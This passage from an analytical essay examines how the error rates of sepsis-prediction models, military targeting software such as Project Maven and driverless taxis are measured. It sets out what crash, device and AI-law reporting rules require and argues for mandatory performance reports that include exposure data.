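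None of these studies shows whether the model is better than clinicians at recognising sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient whom nobody tests or treats for infection does not count as having sepsis. If the model correctly flags such a patient and staff ignore the alert, the records will show a false alarm by the model and no error by the staff.

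## The record of military targeting systems

Much less is publicly known about targeting systems than about driverless taxis or hospital models. In the best-known comparison of an American system with human analysts, published in 2024, the software did worse. The Pentagon does not appear to have released error rates for successive versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system has improved since.

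### Arkin's argument for autonomous weapons

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that machines could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. As evidence of how soldiers behave, he cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. In the report, about 10 percent admitted mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

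Arkin then argues that the causes of such behaviour need not apply to robots. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. Engineers can build it without fear or anger. It could combine information from more sources than a soldier can, and it need not distort evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress sometimes do. He concludes that robots that behaved better than soldiers would save civilian lives, even if they were imperfect.

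Arkin did not claim that anyone had built such a robot. He called his work "very preliminary" and listed daunting problems, including how to tell combatants from civilians and who would be responsible for a robot's actions. In a later debate, he recommended using autonomous weapons only in limited circumstances, such as high-intensity wars between states and specialised missions like clearing rooms or countering snipers, where a robot would need to follow moral standards only for the situations it was designed for.

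Most of this argument concerns design, so it could be right even if the weapons never learned from use. Learning is part of another of Arkin's unsolved problems, which is how a robot could adjust its ethical constraints after breaking a rule. Someone, or some part of the system, would have to recognise that the robot had broken the rule.

The human benchmark is also open to dispute. The Surgeon General's survey recorded attitudes and admitted misconduct, which don't show how often soldiers attack the wrong target. It may also understate misconduct, since 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a colleague who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Frightened infantry are the wrong comparison for software that helps analysts choose buildings to bomb. Those analysts work away from the fighting, so removing fear and anger would probably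 prevent few of their mistakes.

### Why strikes produce poor labels

Damage assessment after a strike mainly establishes whether the weapon hit what it was aimed at and how much it destroyed. It is a poor label for whether the decision to attack was right, because a strike can go as planned and destroy a wrongly chosen building.

Suppose an army strikes 1,000 buildings, of which 950 are military and 50 are civilian buildings that it has misidentified. Its weapons destroy 90 percent of each group. Damage assessment records 900 successes, 45 of them civilian buildings, and 100 failures, 95 of them correctly identified military buildings. The success rate is the same for good and bad choices, so these results don't show which choices were good. If developers treated every success as a correct target, the 45 civilian buildings would enter the training data as examples to follow. An undefended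 school may also be easier to destroy than a bunker, so retraining could favour civilian buildings.

Nobody assesses buildings that the army did not strike, so the records will omit most of the military targets that the system missed. The system's proposals therefore help determine which cases get a label, which is a feedback loop. There is no public information on whether any military retrains its targeting software on damage assessments.

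An investigation on the ground would produce much better labels, but the parties may not even agree on who fired. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health care institutions during the 2026 war in Iran. According to Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, the head of US Central Command denied American involvement in 38 of the 39 cases. Those 38 cases provide no evidence about errors in American targeting if he is right, but if he is wrong about some of them, errors are missing from the record.

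The enemy also adapts. Unlike a sepsis patient, an army tries to fool the software by hiding its vehicles and building decoys, and it has the most reason to do so where the software works well. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Adaptation is a reason to retrain often, but it also makes field data go out of date quickly, and every new version needs testing before soldiers rely on it.

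### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The current version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023), requires the armed services to test any change made to a weapon after its initial operational testing, including changes in behaviour produced by machine learning. The services must also provide for monitoring to identify when a change in the design or conditions of use calls for more tests. A weapon that kept learning in combat would be hard to reconcile with these rules unless the services could test it as fast as it changed.

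Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from those of the approved version that the original approval no longer covers it. They review it once before formal development and again before it enters service. How much a developer can change without new approval therefore depends partly on how broadly officials wrote the original approval.

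The directive covers only weapons, so it seems to exclude software that only proposes targets for people to approve, although such software can influence thousands of strikes. The testing rules cover semi-autonomous weapons, but these weapons do not need the senior review.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons an inadequate response to their risks. The directive does not appear to have changed since. As of June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) listed versions from 2012, 2017 and January 2023, and none later. In July 2026, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update to the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

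### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to have software find objects in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its first combat trials. The article gives no comparable figure for human analysts.

By 2020 the army was using Maven's software to suggest targets. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

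The same Bloomberg report, published in February 2024, compared Maven with people. According to Nordot's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60 percent, and 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data but describes them as accuracy at identifying objects in general, and puts Maven's rate below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

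The tasks and images behind the 80 and 60 percent figures were different, so the drop does not show that Maven got worse. A single accuracy figure also does not establish how many false targets the software would propose. If real targets are rare, most of its detections could be false, as with sepsis alerts.

Air Force Times still relied on the 2024 figures in March 2026, although Maven had by then become a much larger product. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Accuracy at finding tanks is a poor guide to how well it does this job, because software can recognise a building correctly and still have the wrong information about who is inside.

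### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and much of what is known about the targeting comes from unnamed officials.

The claim that the intelligence was out of date is the best-supported part of the account. American databases listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because two computer systems were not connected, according to The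 Decoder.

Accounts of the software's role have shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they thought was a common human error in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view. In September, a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven. The site was entered into Maven with other candidates and became a recommended target for the first day. Both accounts could be true, since relying too heavily on software is also a human error.

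Officials' accounts of warnings are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources said some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it was unclear why they thought it would. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two reports may concern different software or different users. The difference matters for any repair, because adding warnings will not help if staff already ignore existing ones.

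Torpey also reports Palantir's reply that others supply the data and must find its flaws, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. If so, Maven may have worked as designed, but such a system can still contribute to an error when its users expect more of it than that.

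After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said these features had already caught some anomalies. As with Waymo's school-bus repair, people learned from a failure and changed the software. But a few detected anomalies are not enough to establish an error rate, and staff who trusted Maven too much before may now check even less themselves.

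People also made this kind of mistake without Maven. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common. But software can increase the harm by increasing the number of strikes. If 1 percent of target files wrongly list a civilian building as military, an army that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one such building, and an army that strikes 1,000 will hit ten. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for further checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

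The Pentagon's inquiry has not publicly answered these questions. In mid-July, CNN reported that leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike (carried by Egypt Independent as *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). The same week, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress to publish the findings. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the full report had been almost complete for months. If the intelligence review never took place, even a complete report might not explain why the old record survived.

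In October, Bloomberg reported that top officials intended to withhold the Minab school report until after the November midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). The military can learn from the report without publishing it, but outsiders cannot then check whether it has.

### What would test the claim

The Minab strike is only one known error, so it cannot show whether Maven makes more or fewer errors than analysts working without it. The strike also does not test Arkin's proposal, which concerned robots built to enforce the laws of war on narrowly defined missions. To test whether targeting systems are better than people, or are improving, the Pentagon would have to publish different information.

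| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Analysts with the software make fewer errors than analysts without it | Wrongly approved and wrongly rejected targets for both groups, working on the same files with the same time limit |
| A new release is better than the last | The same error counts for each release, on files of comparable difficulty |
| Fewer civilians die by mistake | Results from a random sample of all strikes, investigated whether or not anyone has alleged harm, and the total number of strikes |

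Evaluators could run the first two tests in peacetime, using old target files for which they now know the truth, including files on buildings that have changed use. They would hide the answers from the analysts and use new files for each release so that developers could not train on the test. Such a test could show whether the features that Palantir added after Minab catch other outdated records, and how often they raise false alarms. It would show less about how well the system would handle new forms of enemy camouflage.

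The third test requires far more investigation than militaries normally do. Suppose 2 percent of strikes under one release hit a wrongly chosen target, and the share falls to 1 percent under the next. Investigators would need to examine about 2,300 strikes under each release to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. They would also need access to the sites, which an enemy government may refuse, and the strikes they can examine may not be representative of the rest.

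The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, because an enemy that knows the software fails in snow will move its tanks when it snows. But it could publish overall error rates without naming targets or describing each weakness, and let independent reviewers with security clearance check the details.

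## What operators must report

The Pentagon's public policy does not require it to publish error rates for its targeting software. Companies that run driverless taxis or sell medical AI must report some data, but mostly on individual accidents, and a count of accidents is not an error rate. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count depends on how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm.

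Incomplete reports can still show a trend if the share of crashes that companies report stays the same. Suppose a company reports 100 crashes over 20 million miles one year and 150 over 40 million the next. The reported rate falls by 25 percent, from 5 to 3.75 per million miles, and the improvement is real if the company reported half its crashes in both years. But if the reported share fell from 50 to 37.5 percent, the true rate was 10 per million miles in both years.

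To compare a system with people or with its previous release, an outsider needs to know how many errors it made, how severe they were, how much it was used and which software version it was running. No current set of rules makes all four available.

| Rules | Errors | Exposure | Software version | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order (vehicles) | Crashes | Not required | Required, but companies can ask to keep it secret | Yes |
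| California's 2026 rules (vehicles) | Collisions, system failures, stranded cars, hard braking | Miles driven | Not in the state's summary of the new data | For collisions |
| US adverse-event reports (medical devices) | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that someone links to a device | Not required | Not consistently | Yes |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents, with no duty to publish the reports | Not public | Not public | Not public |

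### The Standing General Order

Before 2021, NHTSA relied on the press, the police and voluntary company reports to learn of crashes involving automated driving. The Standing General Order now requires 106 named companies to report these crashes. The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

A company must report a serious crash within five days of learning of it if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems that do all the driving, such as Waymo's, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle had to be towed. Companies with these systems must also send monthly reports of lesser crashes if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if their car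 hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are exempt from the monthly reports. A crash that wrecks two cars without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital may therefore appear in Waymo's record but not in the record for Tesla's supervised cars. Comparing the two companies' totals would be misleading even if both published their mileage.

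The order is meant to find defects, and it seems to do that reasonably well. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

But the order covers only crashes, so it does not require Waymo to report a taxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything. Some of the 14 public comments NHTSA received in spring 2026 proposed wider reporting. The agency declined to require reports of near misses, citing the burden on companies, and said it also relies on consumer complaints and press reports. Press reports did lead it to investigate the school-bus fault, but they are unlikely to reveal errors that nobody films.

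### The gaps in the crash data

For the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues first had to clean the crash data. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both reported the same Cruise crashes, and Waymo and the contractor that supplied its test drivers had also both filed reports. Nearly all the written accounts were redacted, some completely. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, so the researchers had usable mileage data only for Waymo.

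The 2025 version of the order removed one source of duplicate reports: a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported, unless it has different information. Companies can still ask to keep three items secret: the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would most want these items when judging an update.

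Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate figures for cars with and without a human driver. They also recommend marking the most complete record of each crash, banning fully redacted accounts, and recording damage with standard codes and injuries on the scale that police databases use. They warn that reading every account manually will become unworkable as fleets grow.

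NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and argues that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to companies' work. NHTSA can still request mileage during an investigation, but that does not help researchers, cities or passengers who want to know the crash rate.

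The order runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA is still developing a rule to make the reporting permanent. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* notes that this rule was still on the government's regulatory agenda in July 2026. A separate plan to define measures of driverless cars' safety was at an earlier stage, and no proposed rule was imminent.

### What Cruise left out

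On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In those meetings, staff tried to play a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging. The reviewers thought a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. They did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but they blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

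Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The omission would not have changed Cruise's crash rate, because the crash would still have counted as one injury crash. But it hid the part of the crash that revealed a software defect. A reader could have concluded from the reports that a human driver caused the crash and that the taxi merely failed to avoid a person thrown in front of it.

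California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also paid $500,000 under a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

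The fines were small for a company that had spent billions of dollars, and losing its permits and public trust hurt Cruise far more. The settlement with NHTSA also required Cruise to report its mileage and software updates, which the regulator declines to require from all companies.

### California's new rules

California requires more reporting than the federal government. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), rules adopted on 28 April require companies to report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, along with more kinds of collision. Some provisions take effect in stages.

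Since July 2026, police in the state have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. These notices could reveal errors that cause no crash, like the illegal passes of school buses in Texas, though only when an officer sees them.

Post-release data matter because the testing required before release is too short to measure injury rates. California requires at least 100,000 miles of testing before an ordinary-sized vehicle can enter driverless commercial service, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 0.4 injury crashes over that distance. A vehicle with twice that crash rate would have a 47 percent chance of finishing the test without an injury crash. California also requires a safety case, which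 can draw on much more evidence than the test miles.

The new data will be most useful if the state publishes mileage by city and month, so that researchers can tell whether improvements come from better software or from a move to quieter streets.

### Why device reports miss gradual decline

Medical device makers must tell FDA, usually within 30 days, when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, but they do not have to report malfunctions.

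This works best when a device fails visibly, as when a pump delivers ten times the intended dose. A sepsis model that gradually gets worse doesn't fail visibly. If it used to catch 80 of every 100 patients with sepsis and now catches 70, each of the ten additional misses looks just like the 20 that everyone expected when FDA authorised the model. A doctor would have to suspect the model, rather than the speed of the disease, before thinking of filing a report.

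Even if some doctors filed reports, the decline would be hard to see. If staff reported one miss in 50, reports per 1,000 sepsis patients would rise from four to six, a difference that chance could easily produce. FDA's database also doesn't record how many patients the model scored, so a rise could mean only that more hospitals had bought it.

Outsiders also know little about how makers themselves check for a decline. The 9 percent figure for monitoring plans that Dolin and colleagues cite appears to come from a 2024 review in npj Digital Medicine by Muralidharan and colleagues, who read the public approval documents of 692 AI devices. The review found more narrowly that 9 percent of the documents included a *prospective study* for surveillance after release. A maker can monitor its device without running such a study, or without describing its monitoring in a public document. The figure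 is therefore good evidence that outsiders can see little, but it doesn't show that 91 percent of makers have no plan.

### FDA's request and the replies

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) observes that developers test many AI devices mainly on old records or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. FDA asked what people measure in real use, where they get the data, what prompts them to look more closely, and what they do when performance falls. It was particularly interested in methods that hospitals already use on a large scale.

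The request was not guidance and proposed no new duty. In draft guidance that January, FDA had advised makers to describe how they would carry out any device monitoring they planned, but draft guidance is not binding either.

Device makers mostly answered that the existing rules are enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes AdvaMed, a trade association, as opposing new frameworks "uniquely for AI". The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that makers of all devices must already monitor feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and make improvements.

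Makers already have to monitor their products, but complaints have the same weakness as adverse-event reports, because someone must first notice an error and blame the device. A maker's quality records are also mostly private. FDA inspectors can examine them, but a hospital choosing between two sepsis models cannot. The device company Olympus said that makers already collect device logs and complaints. If so, a yearly summary of the logs should not cost them much, although logs without labels cannot show how many patients a model missed.

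The American Hospital Association wanted FDA to change its reporting form, which sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths and has no category for risks such as drift or bias. New categories would make the reports FDA receives easier to analyse, but they would do little to reveal a gradual decline in performance, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed.

The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, also favoured existing tools, but thought these could include compulsory studies of high-risk devices after release. Such studies would come much closer to measuring an error rate than complaints or a better form would.

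### European and British duties

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. A supplier must also report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, once it finds a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must generally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

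These duties apply only partly to the three recurring examples. The Act excludes military systems and leaves driverless taxis mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. A sepsis model can be high-risk, in which case its maker would have to monitor it. But the maker would report harm to patients under medical device law, and would file incident reports under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination.

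Outsiders will learn little from the reports because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, different authorities receive them and none has a mandate to combine or publish them. The Act also does not specify how suppliers should analyse their monitoring data, so two makers of similar devices could both comply and still produce results that nobody can compare.

The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for software such as Fibresolve, because a hospital could delete the logs before half of its patients had a final diagnosis.

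The Act, as passed in 2024, set start dates of August 2026 for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, and August 2027 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to requiring a measure of performance. The government must monitor how authorised self-driving vehicles perform on the roads and report annually. The Act also sets a standard above the human average, requiring the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The public can sensibly want this standard, but it is hard to test without a crash rate for such drivers.

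The British law also deals with the problem that Cruise exposed. Under the Act, a company commits a crime if it gives false information about a vehicle's safety or withholds relevant information. The Act also has independent inspectors investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well this works.

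International rules may eventually narrow the differences between countries. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for automated driving, with the US, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour. According to NHTSA, the draft regulation covers monitoring after release, a safety case and a safety management system. Countries still have to write the regulation into their own rules.

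### The case for mandatory performance reports

Mandatory reports of errors and exposure would let outsiders calculate the error rates that companies now publish only if they choose to. Objections to such reporting concern cost, confidentiality and duplication.

The cost argument against reporting is weak for vehicles. NHTSA estimates that the whole Standing General Order costs companies about $2.4 million a year, at two hours of staff time per report. Even that may be too high, because the estimate assumes about 9,100 new crash reports a year, almost four times the recent pace. NHTSA received reports of 1,304 crashes between mid-June and the end of 2025, or about 2,400 a year.

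If all 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report crashes of automated driving systems also filed a monthly mileage report, and each report took two hours, the reports would add about 1,600 hours of work and about $200,000 a year, or 8 percent of the order's estimated cost. Breaking down the mileage by city and software version would take more work at first, but a company that runs a fleet of taxis already needs to know where its cars are and what software they run.

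NHTSA's better argument is that requiring companies to report mileage would change the order's purpose. An investigator should examine a crash that reveals a dangerous defect, however many miles the fleet has driven. But mileage also helps investigators find defects. Twenty similar crashes are much more alarming in a fleet that has driven 1 million miles than in one that has driven 100 million, and without the mileage they might not stand out.

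Workload is a more serious objection in hospitals, because someone has to establish which patients were sick. Suppose a regulator wants to estimate every quarter what share of sepsis cases a model catches, to within about 8 percentage points. If the model catches about 80 percent, the estimate requires roughly 90 patients with sepsis. At a prevalence of 5 percent, reviewers would have to check about 1,800 randomly chosen charts to find them. At 15 minutes a chart, this would take one hospital 450 hours a quarter, but fifty hospitals sharing the work would need only nine hours each. The shared estimate would be an average that could hide a hospital where the model performs poorly, so local checks would still be needed.

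Companies have legitimate reasons to hide some details from competitors, but outsiders do not need those details to calculate an error rate. A regulator could give each software version a code, such as "release 14", that reveals nothing about its design but lets researchers group crashes and miles by release. It could also publish mileage a few months late, so rivals do not learn where a company is expanding. Waymo already publishes its mileage by city and continues to grow. Hospitals could report totals without identifying any patient.

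The complaint about duplication is justified. California's requirements overlap with the federal ones, as Inside Global Tech notes, and a company operating in ten states could face ten different forms. NHTSA wants consistent federal reporting instead. But California collects mileage, which the federal order leaves out, so dropping the state's requirement now would remove information that no other rule provides. A single national report that included mileage would deal with both problems, and the permanent rule NHTSA is developing is an obvious place to require it.

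Performance reports would also need checking, because a company that reports its errors honestly looks worse than one that does not. NHTSA has rejected proposals for independent verification of crash reports, partly because it would delay them. The delay is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but a regulator could still audit a random sample months later, comparing the written account with the full video and the car's logs. Such an audit of Cruise's report would have found that it left out the 20 feet the car dragged a pedestrian.
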